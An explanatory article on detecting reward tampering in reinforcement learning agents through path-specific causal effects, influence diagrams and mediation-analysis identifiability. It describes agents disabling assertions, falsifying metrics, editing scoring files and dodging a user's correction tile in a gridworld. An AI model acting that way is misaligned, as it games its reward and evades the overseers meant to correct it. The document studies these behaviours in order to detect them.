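# Path-specific causal effects as a test for reward tampering

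## Why does it matter which causal path a reward travelled?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent using a numerical score called the reward. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Designers choose the reward so that a high total should go with a finished task, but an agent can also raise the total by changing whatever produces the number. Researchers call this reward tampering. One test for it uses path-specific causal effects, which measure how much of an action's influence on an outcome passes along selected causal paths. The test counts influence on reward as illegitimate when it passes along a path that the designer did not intend.

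The concern is no longer hypothetical. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents disabled assertions (checks that halt a program when something is wrong), leaked labels or falsified intermediate metrics in their task sandboxes. Such changes can improve the measured result without advancing the task.

### Observed and intended reward

The reward process is everything that turns events into the number an agent receives. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), it usually includes an implemented reward function, typically a program running on a nearby computer, and a mechanism that collects sensory data as input to that program. Often there is also a channel through which the user can update the program. These parts are in the same world as the agent, so the agent's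 actions may be able to affect them. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. In a hypothetical case involving the inputs, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

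Two rewards are therefore in play. Write $S_t$ for the state of the task at time t, $\Theta_t$ for the setting of the reward function at that time, and $\Theta_*$ for the setting that the designer has in mind. The observed reward is the number the agent actually receives:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

The intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward process worked as the designer meant:

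$$R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*)$$

A standard agent maximises the expected sum of observed rewards. Intended reward is not part of its objective, so it affects the agent's behaviour only to the extent that it correlates with observed reward. The two can differ because the designer wrote the wrong reward function. They can also differ because the agent changed $\Theta_t$, which a designer who looks only at observed rewards cannot directly detect.

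### Setting a variable by hand

Asking which path an influence took requires a model that represents each path separately. A structural causal model, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function from its direct causes and a random term. The random terms are independent of one another and represent whatever the model leaves out. No variable can cause itself, either directly or through other variables.

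Four variables are enough for the simplest case of tampering. An action A changes the task state S and the reward-function setting Θ, and S and Θ together determine the reward R. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

A → S → R

A → Θ → R

Suppose the agent is a warehouse robot. S is the number of parcels on the correct shelf, Θ is the number of points per parcel, and the reward is R = Θ × S. At the start, one parcel is on the shelf and each parcel earns one point. The robot can wait, which changes nothing. It can sort, which raises S to 2, or it can edit the scoring file, which raises Θ to 2. Assuming no randomness, waiting yields a reward of 1, while sorting (1 × 2) and editing (2 × 1) each yield 2.

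Setting a variable by hand means replacing the function that normally computes it with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. Setting Θ to 2 is written do(Θ = 2). This differs from observing that Θ equals 2, from which we can infer that the robot edited the file, so it sorted nothing and R is 2. If we instead set Θ to 2 by hand while the robot sorts, R is 4.

The value set by hand may itself come from a hypothetical. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects the students' test results, partly through attendance. One can ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell to whatever it would have been with the lecture online. The model gives a definite answer, although no choice open to the lecturer produces that combination.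 In the warehouse, the matching question is what the robot would earn if it sorted but Θ took the value it would have had under editing. The answer is again 4. These mixed hypotheticals are called nested counterfactuals, and they make it possible to describe influence through one variable alone.

### Diagrams and incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its rewards. By convention, decisions are squares (A in the warehouse graph), rewards are diamonds (R), and all other variables are circles (S and Θ). An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

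The diagram shows only which variables may depend on which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combines it with a structural causal model by giving a function to every variable except the decision. The agent supplies the missing function, its policy, which picks an action based on what the agent observes. Adding a policy produces an ordinary structural causal model, so one can set its variables to chosen values.

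With that machinery one can ask whether an agent would use its decision to control some variable X. It would do so only if controlling X were both useful and possible. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined an earlier concept, the intervention incentive, which required only usefulness. Carey and colleagues pointed out that under this definition a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about.

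The instrumental control incentive repairs this. It is present on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a situation c that can arise at the moment of decision, and an alternative decision d, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R_{X_d}\mid c]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R\mid c]$$

where R stands for the agent's total reward. On the right is the reward that the agent expects from acting optimally. On the left is the same expectation with one change: X takes the value that it would have had under d, while the agent's action still affects everything else in the usual way. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X matters to its reward, whether as something to gain or something to lose.

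In the warehouse, sorting and editing are both optimal. If the robot sorts but Θ takes the value it would have under editing, the reward rises from 2 to 4. If the robot edits but Θ takes the value it would have under waiting, the reward falls from 2 to 1. Such a substitution also changes the reward for a robot that picks between sorting and editing at random, so there is an instrumental control incentive on Θ.

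The same calculation finds an incentive on S. With S at its waiting value, the sorting robot earns 1, and with S at its sorting value, the editing robot earns 4. The designer wanted an incentive on S, since without one the robot would have no reason to sort parcels. The definition identifies means to reward but doesn't determine which of them are legitimate, so that judgement has to come from somewhere else.

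The definition of an instrumental control incentive also excludes side effects. If every optimal policy scuffs the warehouse floor but the floor's condition does not affect reward, the agent has no such incentive on the floor. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention: an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is downstream of its decision and upstream of its utility.

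### What a path can and cannot establish

Applying the definition requires the functions and the probabilities, which a designer rarely has. The diagram is useful because it provides a rule that needs only the arrows. Everitt and colleagues prove in *Agent Incentives* that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward.

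If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward, then either no directed path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to a reward. In the first case, X has the same value under d as it had anyway, for every setting of the random terms, so setting X to that value changes nothing. In the second case, setting X to any value leaves the reward unchanged. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so there is no incentive. For any diagram that does contain such a path, the proof constructs functions under which the incentive exists.

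A diagram admits an incentive if *some* choice of functions consistent with its arrows produces one, but the functions in the real system may be different. An arrow from Θ to R means that R may depend on Θ, though the actual function could ignore it. Everitt and colleagues give an example from tampering in which the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, so an agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the path through Θ is still in the diagram. A missing path therefore rules out an incentive, but finding out whether a path that is present creates one requires examining the system itself.

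A missing path is informative only if the diagram is right. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the causal relationships must be known, and adds that they often follow from how a designer built the agent and its objective. This seems most convincing for the arrows into R, since whoever wrote the reward program knows what it reads. It is much harder to list in advance everything a capable agent's actions can affect, and the Super Mario bug is an arrow that nobody would have drawn. Diagrams also don't show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

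The restriction to a single decision is less severe than it looks, because we can treat the choice of an entire policy as one decision, or hold the agent's later actions fixed and analyse only the current one.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through the problem in a gridworld, a five-by-five board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The board contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area in the top right corner. The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it. The designer wants the agent to bring diamonds to the goal area and keep rocks out of it.

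Two parameters make up the reward function. At each time step the observed reward is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

and each parameter is either +1 or −1. The correct setting is +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The episode starts with the wrong one, which rewards rocks instead of diamonds.

Three special tiles change the parameters when the agent walks over them. The user's tile sets both parameters to their correct values, which represents a person noticing the mistake and fixing it. The other two tiles, near the bottom of the left edge, represent the parameters, and each flips the sign of its parameter when the agent stands on it. The agent starts in the top row with a wall on its right and the user directly below. The ordinary way out leads past the user, but the agent can also step left and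 go around.

The designer assumes that the agent will neither walk around the user nor visit the parameter tiles. An agent that does either can collect more observed reward. The table shows the reward per time step, calculated from the formula, once the objects are in the goal area.

| What the agent does | Θ for diamonds | Θ for rocks | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
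| Goes round the user, delivers both rocks | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Gets both parameters to +1, delivers everything | +1 | +1 | +3 | −1 |

An optimal standard agent behaves as in the bottom row, setting both parameters to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. From the starting values, this takes only one visit to the diamond parameter's tile, provided that the agent avoids the user, whose correction would turn the rock parameter back to −1. The agent is optimising correctly, because this behaviour yields the highest total of the quantity specified in its objective.

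DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public suite of test environments, includes a version of the environment. It differs in that there is no user tile, the parameters start at their correct values, and the larger of its two boards has three rocks. The visible reward depends on the current position of the parameter switches, while a hidden reward always gives +1 for a diamond in the goal area and −1 for a rock. If the agent flips the rock switch and pushes the diamond and all three rocks into the goal area, each time step adds 4 to the visible score and subtracts 2 from the hidden one.

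### Why the total is not enough

In the causal influence diagram for the gridworld, the first action $A_1$ affects the next reward $R_2$ by two routes. One is $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, where the agent moves objects. The other is $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, where it changes what the objects are worth. Everitt and colleagues observe that the user benefits from the states and rarely from the reward parameters directly, so the agent should use the route through the state. But a standard agent's objective contains only $R_2$, where both routes end, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

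For the warehouse robot, sorting and editing each raise the reward from 1 to 2, so an objective that consists only of R ranks them equally. In the gridworld, that kind of objective ranks the tampering run highest. That run also delivers the diamond, so checking whether the agent did any of its task can't separate tampering runs from honest ones. The run's +3 combines influence through S and influence through Θ in a single number.

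DeepMind's hidden score exposes the problem immediately, but only because the programmers of a toy world could write down the intended reward. According to the suite's documentation, in real examples this function is only implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it. If the designer had access, they could train the agent on it, and the question of which causal path a reward travelled would not arise.

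Another remedy would be to keep one reward function and add a penalty for tampering to it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains why this can fail even when the penalty is well specified. The penalty reaches the agent through Θ, the physical implementation of the reward function. If the agent can modify Θ, the modified version may no longer contain the penalty.

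Sorting and editing affect reward through different paths, and the total reward does not show which path the influence took. A test for tampering therefore has to determine how much of an action's effect on reward came through S and how much through Θ. Farquhar and colleagues base their training objective on this division, which requires a definition of an action's effect along some paths and not others.

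## What is a path-specific effect, and when can data reveal it?

Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes by which a cause influences an outcome. Epidemiologists use it to ask how much of a drug's benefit comes from the drug itself and how much from what patients do while taking it. Courts face a similar question when they decide whether an employer responded to an applicant's sex or to qualifications that differ between the sexes. A variable on a route between cause and outcome is called a mediator. In the warehouse, the parcel count S and the points per parcel Θ are mediators between the robot's action and its reward.

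### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of an action a is the difference it makes to an outcome Y, relative to a default action $\bar a$, through all causal paths together. If Y(a) is the value that Y would take under a, the average total effect is

$$TE=\mathbb{E}[Y(a)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(\bar a)]$$

An experimenter can estimate it by assigning the two actions at random and comparing the averages.

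The total effect is sometimes the wrong quantity to measure. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), recalls a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis, so the total effect depends on how likely women in the population are to become pregnant. The pill's direct biological effect is more stable. To isolate it, one has to vary the pill while holding pregnancy fixed, and choose the value at which to fix it.

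The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at the same value for everyone, while the natural direct effect leaves each person's mediator at the value it would have had under the default. The two effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain treatment, which works for him only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps his aspirin intake at its untreated level of zero, where the treatment does nothing. If he is given aspirin whether or not he is treated, the treatment works, so the controlled direct effect is positive.

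For a mediator M, the natural direct and indirect effects are

$$NDE=\mathbb{E}[Y(a,M(\bar a))]-\mathbb{E}[Y(\bar a)]$$

$$NIE=\mathbb{E}[Y(\bar a,M(a))]-\mathbb{E}[Y(\bar a)]$$

The natural direct effect is the effect of changing the action while keeping the mediator as it would have been without that change, and the natural indirect effect is the effect of keeping the action and changing only the mediator. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because the direct arrow from action to outcome has no variable on it that could be held fixed to switch the arrow off. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl kept their definition and changed the name.

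### Choosing which arrows carry the new action

A tampering test needs more than a division into direct and indirect, since both of the robot's routes to reward are indirect. Pearl's paper generalises the idea to any set of paths. The designer picks a subgraph g, which contains the arrows that are to carry the influence of the new action. Every other arrow behaves as if the agent had taken the default action. The calculation for one episode then has three steps:

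1. Work out every variable under the default action and record the values.
2. Work out every variable again under the candidate action, with the same random terms. Where an arrow belongs to g, the variable at its head receives the current value of the variable at its tail. Where an arrow does not belong to g, it receives the recorded default value.
3. Subtract the outcome in step 1 from the outcome in step 2.

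In symbols, Pearl splits the direct causes of each variable $V_i$ into the causes linked to it in g, written $pa_i(g)$, and the rest, written $pa_i(\bar g)$. He then replaces the function $f_i$ with

$$f_i^*(pa_i,u;g)=f_i\big(pa_i(g),\,pa_i^*(\bar g),\,u\big)$$

where u stands for the random terms and $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ for the values that the remaining causes would have under the default action. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this modified model.

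The method blocks arrows between variables, but the variables can still change for other reasons. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. If the manufacturer removes that side effect, people still get headaches from other causes. Likewise, Θ can still change when the arrow from the robot's action to Θ is blocked. If the warehouse manager would have raised the points per parcel anyway, the raise is part of the recorded default values, and the robot's reward in step 2 reflects it.

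### Splitting a product

Suppose the warehouse robot's default action leaves two parcels on the shelf, worth one point each. A candidate action adds a third parcel and also rewrites the scoring file so that each parcel earns four points. The reward is still R = S·Θ. The table lists all four combinations of S and Θ, including the two mixed ones that neither action produces.

| S comes from | Θ comes from | Reward | Change from default |
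|---|---|---|---|
| default (2) | default (1) | 2 | 0 |
| candidate (3) | default (1) | 3 | 1 |
| default (2) | candidate (4) | 8 | 6 |
| candidate (3) | candidate (4) | 12 | 10 |

The total effect is 10. The effect through S alone is 1 and the effect through Θ alone is 6, which leaves 3 unaccounted for. Writing out the change in the product shows where the 3 comes from:

$$10=\underbrace{(3-2)\cdot 1}_{S}+\underbrace{2\cdot(4-1)}_{\Theta}+\underbrace{(3-2)(4-1)}_{\text{both}}$$

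The last term, the interaction, is the three extra points the third parcel earns because the robot edited the file. It would be zero if the robot had done only one of the two things.

The arithmetic does not determine which path the interaction belongs to. Pearl's definition measures the effect through S with Θ at its default value, which gives 1. We could equally measure what the third parcel adds with Θ at 4, its value in the edited file. Moving S from 2 to 3 then raises the reward from 8 to 12, so the effect through S is 4. For the same behaviour, the "legitimate share" of the robot's gain is therefore 10 per cent by the first measure and 40 per cent by the second.

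Pearl proves that the total effect of changing from default to candidate equals the effect of that change through one set of paths, minus the effect of the reverse change through the remaining paths. Here the effect through S is 1. Undoing the edit while the third parcel stays on the shelf takes the reward from 12 to 3, an effect of −9, so the total effect is 1 − (−9) = 10. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls the two kinds of component "pure" and "total" path-specific effects. Only the total kind includes the interaction, so a pure effect along some paths plus a total effect along the others equals the effect of the whole change.

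For a tampering test, the pure effect through S seems the better choice, because the three disputed points exist only because of the edit. But this measure works poorly when the default value of Θ is unsuitable. Suppose both S and Θ are zero by default, and the candidate action raises S to 3 and Θ to 4. The reward goes from 0 to 12, yet neither path contributes anything on its own because, as with the aspirin patient, each factor works only in the presence of the other. An objective that counted only the pure effect through S would give the robot no credit for delivering three parcels. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on the default action, which is itself a design choice.

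If the reward is instead a sum, the effect through each variable is the same whatever value the other variable has. With R = S + Θ, the same two actions give rewards of 3 and 7, so the total effect is 4, of which 1 comes through S and 3 through Θ.

### Two worlds in one formula

The table was easy to fill in because the reward function was known and nothing was random. A designer who doesn't know the functions has to work from data, which may not be enough to determine the effect. An effect is experimentally identifiable if the causal graph and the results of every possible experiment on its variables allow only one value for it. If they allow more than one, collecting more data won't determine which is correct.

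To find the effect through S, the designer needs the average of R(S(a), Θ($\bar a$)). But an episode reveals S(a) only if the robot takes the candidate action, and Θ($\bar a$) only if it takes the default, so no episode reveals both. In Pearl's example, a researcher can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment only by treating him, and then he is no longer untreated. Randomisation doesn't help, because the two groups consist of different people. Robins and Greenland observed that a researcher would have to test the same people twice. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that such a trial would have to observe a person under one condition, restore everything to its earlier state and then observe the same person under the other.

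For the product reward, one can write down exactly what is missing:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(a)\,\Theta(\bar a)]=\mathbb{E}[S(a)]\;\mathbb{E}[\Theta(\bar a)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(S(a),\Theta(\bar a)\big)$$

Two separate experiments give the two averages. The covariance is positive if episodes in which the candidate action would deliver many parcels also tend to be episodes in which the default action would leave the points high. It depends on what both actions would do in the same episode, but only one of them can be taken, so comparing separate groups of episodes gives no information about it.

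In a structural causal model whose random terms are independent, which researchers call Markovian, the covariance is zero as long as S and Θ do not affect each other. The action is fixed in each world, so S(a) depends only on the random term of S, and Θ($\bar a$) only on the random term of Θ. For a general reward function, the same reasoning gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(S(a),\Theta(\bar a))]=\sum_{s,\theta}\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,\theta]\;P(s\mid a)\;P(\theta\mid\bar a)$$

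and ordinary data can estimate every factor on the right. So in the simplest tampering graph, with its two separate routes, the effect through S is identifiable, provided that the independence is real.

With R = S + Θ, the average of S(a) + Θ($\bar a$) is the sum of two averages, so no covariance appears. Andrews and Didelez credit Robins and Greenland with the general result that if, for each individual, the direct effect of the action does not vary with the mediator, then experiments identify the natural effects without any assumption that spans two worlds. The interaction that made the legitimate share ambiguous also makes it hard to measure.

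### The recanting witness

Often a reward process reads the task state, so the two routes are not separate. Suppose the warehouse scoring file updates itself according to what is on the shelf. The action then affects S, S affects both Θ and R, and Θ affects R:

A → S → R

A → S → Θ → R

The designer wants to count the first path and block the second. In Pearl's procedure, R receives the candidate value of S directly, while Θ responds to the default value of S, so S has to take two values in the same episode.

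Pearl's paper contains an effect of this kind. He noted that it is not identifiable even in a Markovian model, and left it to readers to find out which effects are. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, solved the problem with a condition on the graph. Take a set of blocked arrows and look for a variable W, other than the action itself, such that

- an unblocked path leads from the action to W,
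- an unblocked path leads from W to the outcome, and
- a blocked path also leads from W to the outcome.

They call such a variable a recanting witness, because W behaves along one path as if the agent had taken one action and along the other as if it had taken a different one. They prove that the path-specific effect is not experimentally identifiable if a recanting witness exists, and that it is identifiable if none exists and the model is Markovian. In the warehouse with the self-updating file, S is a recanting witness.

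Farquhar and colleagues rely on this theorem, but their statement of it appears to contain an extra negation. As printed, an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such node W. They then give the state after the first step as an example of such a node and conclude that, beyond a single time step, experiments do not identify the effects they want to use. This conclusion follows from the theorem as Avin and colleagues prove it and contradicts the printed sentence. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) also gives the condition as Avin and colleagues do. The conclusion matters for any agent that acts over time. In Farquhar and colleagues' general model, the task state after the first action influences both later rewards and later values of the variables that the designer wants to protect, so it plays the same role as S in the warehouse.

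The proof that a witness prevents identification uses two models that predict the same results for every experiment but give different values for the effect. The same numbers can be used in the warehouse example. Let S be 1 if a parcel reaches the shelf and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of day, and nobody can tell beforehand which kind it is.

| Kind of day | Model 1, default | Model 1, candidate | Model 2, default | Model 2, candidate |
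|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, the parcel arrives on one day in three under the default action and on two days in three under the candidate action. If the file sets Θ = 1 + S, and R = S·Θ as before, a delivered parcel earns 2 points. The average reward is then 2/3 under the default and 4/3 under the candidate, so the total effect is 2/3. No experiment can distinguish the models, because they differ only in how they pair the outcomes in the two columns within a day.

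The effect along A → S → R is the average of S(a)·(1 + S($\bar a$)), minus the default average of 2/3. In the first model, the mixed rewards on the three days are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3, so the effect is zero. In the second model, they are 2, 1 and 0, which average 1, so the effect is 1/3. The intended path therefore produced none of the robot's gain in the first model and half of it in the second, and even unlimited testing would not reveal which model is correct.

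If the designer is also willing to assume that the candidate action never fails on a day when the default would have succeeded, that rules out the first model and fixes the effect at 1/3. Statisticians call this kind of assumption monotonicity. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives it as an example of an assumption that researchers have to add before experiments can identify the joint behaviour of one variable under two actions. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists experiments and assumptions that could narrow down an unknown effect, and it puts monotonicity among the assumptions because no trial can measure the quantity involved.

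Whether a path-specific effect is identifiable can depend on where the designer places the block. Avin and colleagues illustrate this with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose researchers want to know the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use held at what it would have been without AZT. This effect is not identifiable because pneumonia also affects survival directly, which makes it a recanting witness. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable because, in their graph, headaches affect survival only through painkiller use.

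They also prove that every identifiable path-specific effect in a Markovian model is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action. If the robot edits the scoring file directly, the designer can block A → Θ. But if it affects the file through the shelf, the only arrow leaving the action is A → S, and blocking it would also block the legitimate path.

### The dispute over cross-world independence

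Even where there is no recanting witness, identification depends on the covariance between S(a) and Θ($\bar a$) being zero. The assumption behind it is cross-world independence. In mediation analysis it takes the form

$$Y(a,m)\perp M(a')\quad\text{for all }m$$

The outcome under one action, with the mediator set to m, must be independent of the value the mediator would take under another action. Pearl's models imply this for graphs as simple as the two-route one because their random terms are independent. In 1986, Robins introduced a weaker class of models, which implies the same independences within any single world for a given graph but places no restrictions on relations between worlds. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) compares these two classes with two others.

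Robins and his supporters object that the extra independences in Pearl's models affect the answer but have no consequences that an experiment could test. They also question whether the effect has a precise meaning when nobody has described a manipulation that would produce Y(a, M(a')). In a discussion on Pearl's website (Robins, Richardson and Pearl, 2010), Robins and Richardson argued that causation must be related to manipulation to make clear which counterfactual world is meant. The examples in Pearl's paper offer a reply of sorts. A manufacturer who removes a side effect, or a firm that hides a decision from a competitor, switches off one path and leaves the others on, even if the model contains no variable for doing so.

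Andrews and Didelez looked for a realistic case in which the assumption fails although no recanting witness is visible. In their example, the treatment is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is walking speed, and the outcome is quality of life. A gene damages the knee joint and slows people down. Surgery removes the gene's effect on walking, since the new joint is artificial, but the gene also impairs healing, so carriers get worse scars, which reduce their quality of life. Without surgery, then, the gene affects quality of life only through walking speed, while with surgery it affects quality of life through scarring and has no effect on walking speed. It therefore doesn't confound the relation between walking speed and quality of life within either group, and a randomised trial would not reveal the problem. But the gene does link walking speed without surgery to quality of life with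 surgery, and the natural direct effect combines these two quantities.

If the gene were in the graph, the random terms of the remaining variables could be independent again, and Pearl's result would apply to the larger model. The two sides seem to disagree about whether a researcher can be confident that no such variable is missing when no single-world experiment would expose it. The reward process could have a similar missing variable. For example, a network fault might affect parcel handling only when the robot takes the candidate action, and the scoring file only when it takes the default. A log of either kind of episode would look normal.

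Andrews and Didelez calculated the error of the standard formula in 327,680 hypothetical versions of the knee example. With an outcome that takes only two values, the error stayed within 0.04. That is small in absolute terms, but in one of the worst cases the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, which is too small by more than two thirds. With a continuous outcome, the largest errors were about three standard deviations of the outcome's random term. The two researchers built every version to violate the assumption, so these results are little evidence of how often it fails in practice.

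The argument is unresolved. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating the two kinds of belief. Analysts would explicitly choose how the worlds are connected, without claiming to estimate it, and experimental results would constrain everything else. In a tampering test, this would at least show which part of a verdict rests on evidence.

### Bounds and replacement effects

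Researchers who don't want to assume cross-world independence can report the range of values that the experiments allow. In the warehouse with the self-updating file, the unknown is the share of days when the parcel would arrive under both actions. Given the rates of one in three and two in three, that share is between 0 and 1/3, so the effect along A → S → R is also between 0 and 1/3. The two models in the table are at the two ends of this range. Such bounds can be too wide to be useful. In the knee case with a true effect of −0.055, they run from −0.424 to 0.566, so they don't determine even the sign of the effect.

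A second approach is to estimate a different quantity, the interventional effect. It replaces the mediator value each unit would have had under the default action with one drawn at random from the mediator's distribution under that action. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) recommends interventional effects when the treatment affects an earlier mediator that influences both a later mediator and the outcome. S is such an earlier mediator in the warehouse, and natural effects through the later mediator are not identifiable there even if researchers observe S.

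However, an interventional effect can differ from the path-specific effect by more than sampling error. In the warehouse, Θ averages 4/3 under the default. If Θ is drawn at random from its default distribution, the average reward is 2/3 × 4/3 = 8/9 with the candidate action and 1/3 × 4/3 = 4/9 with the default. The interventional effect that bypasses Θ is therefore 4/9, which is larger than any value the path-specific effect could have. The random draw breaks the link between a day's parcel and that day's points, and much of the reward in this warehouse depends on that link. Andrews and Didelez point out that interventional direct and indirect effects may also fail to add up to the total effect, though *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* notes that they do add up to an analogue of the total effect with randomly drawn mediators.

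Separable effects are defined by splitting the action into components rather than by intervening on the mediator. The idea, which goes back to Robins and Richardson, is that a treatment may have two components, one that influences the outcome only through the mediator and one that influences it only in other ways. In practice the components always occur together, but one can imagine administering one without the other, and a single-world experiment that did so would reveal the path-specific effect. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) gives separability as one of the conditions under which an interventional effect meets the requirements for a measure of an indirect effect. A robot's action may literally separate into an arm movement that changes the shelf and a network message that changes the scoring file, and the designer could test the arm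 movement with the message withheld.

A related technique, counterfactual randomisation, acts on individual arrows in the causal diagram. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes it as changing the value that reaches selected mechanisms while others still receive the original. An experimenter with this access could combine the two worlds in one episode by passing the candidate action to the shelf and the default action to the scoring file. This does not solve the problem of the recanting witness, because the experimenter would also have to give the scoring file the shelf count that the default action would have produced, and would need to know that count in an episode where the robot took the other action. Separable effects have the same limit. If everything the robot does to the file passes through the shelf, no component of the action can affect the file without also affecting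 the shelf. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) similarly concludes that, in medicine, separable effects can no longer be interpreted as mediated effects when such an intermediate variable is present.

Nabi and Benkeser (2026) take another approach in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*. They assume a "susceptibility marker", a characteristic that exists before treatment and encodes the value the mediator would take in the reference group. The marker makes that counterfactual value available in the actual world. Nabi and Benkeser note that how useful this is in practice depends on whether researchers can justify such a marker in the application at hand. A reward process may supply one, because many default actions would leave the scoring file unchanged. The file's current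 contents then give Θ($\bar a$), which is no longer random once the designer has read the file, so the troublesome covariance is zero.

A designer with a simulator can run one episode under the default action, restore the starting state and the random numbers, and run it again under the candidate action, which no clinical trial can do. This is the trial without carry-over that Robins and Greenland asked for, and it yields both values of a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute path-specific effects in simulation, where they note that one can assume the independence that experiments can't establish. The answer then depends on how the simulator connects the two worlds. For example, both models in the three-day table would pass as accurate simulators of the same warehouse, but they would lead to different conclusions about the robot.

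## When does the test call an influence on reward tampering?

Before applying the test, a designer has to supply a causal diagram, a set of blocked paths and a default action $\bar a$. An action's influence on reward then counts as tampering to the extent that it travels along a blocked path. In the warehouse, where the designer blocks A → Θ → R, that amount is

$$T(a)=\mathbb{E}[R(S(a),\Theta(a))]-\mathbb{E}[R(S(a),\Theta(\bar a))]$$

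The first term is the reward the robot receives. The second is the reward the same parcels would have earned if the scoring file were as the default action leaves it. T(a) is the total effect minus the pure effect through S, so it includes the interaction between the two paths.

### Structure, incentive and effect

People who object to an "unintended path to reward" may mean different things. The structural reading is that the diagram contains a directed path from the action through Θ to the reward. The incentive reading is that an optimal agent could gain by using this path, which researchers usually formalise as an instrumental control incentive on Θ. The effect reading is that T(a) is nonzero for the action the agent took.

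A few versions of the warehouse show how these can differ. Waiting is the default and leaves one parcel on the shelf, worth one point. Sorting raises the count to four. Editing leaves one parcel on the shelf and raises Θ to 2, except in the last row, where it raises Θ to 10.

| Reward program | Action taken | Path through Θ in the diagram | Control incentive on Θ | T(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = S (ignores the file) | edit | yes | no | 0 |
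| R = Θ·S | sort | yes | yes | 0 |
| R = Θ·S, capped at 4 | edit | yes | no | 1 |
| R = Θ·S, large edit | edit | yes | yes | 9 |

The sorting robot is the least obvious case. Sorting yields a reward of 4 and editing the file yields only 2, so an optimal robot leaves the file alone. It still has a control incentive on Θ, because four parcels at the edited rate would yield 8. The definition varies Θ separately from the action's other effects, so an agent can have this incentive even when no action available to it gains reward overall by changing Θ.

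With the cap, sorting already earns the maximum, so an optimal robot gains nothing by changing the file. But a badly trained robot that edits it anyway earns 2 instead of 1, and all of the gain comes through Θ. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) points out that an instrumental control incentive corresponds, in mediation analysis, to a natural indirect effect under every optimal policy. The incentive describes what the objective makes worthwhile, while T(a) describes a single action, which need not be optimal.

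Showing that a diagram admits an incentive is easily confused with showing that an agent has one. *MONA* (2025) studies a training method in which each action is optimised for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. According to its main theorem about incentives, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over those of the current step. The limit on the MONA agent's incentives follows from missing paths in the diagram. The claim about the ordinary agent is stronger than its proof, which finds a path and so shows only that the diagram admits an incentive.

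### Tampering as a broken condition

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering in terms of the designer's assumptions, without measuring an effect. The designer expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by making some of those conditions fail.

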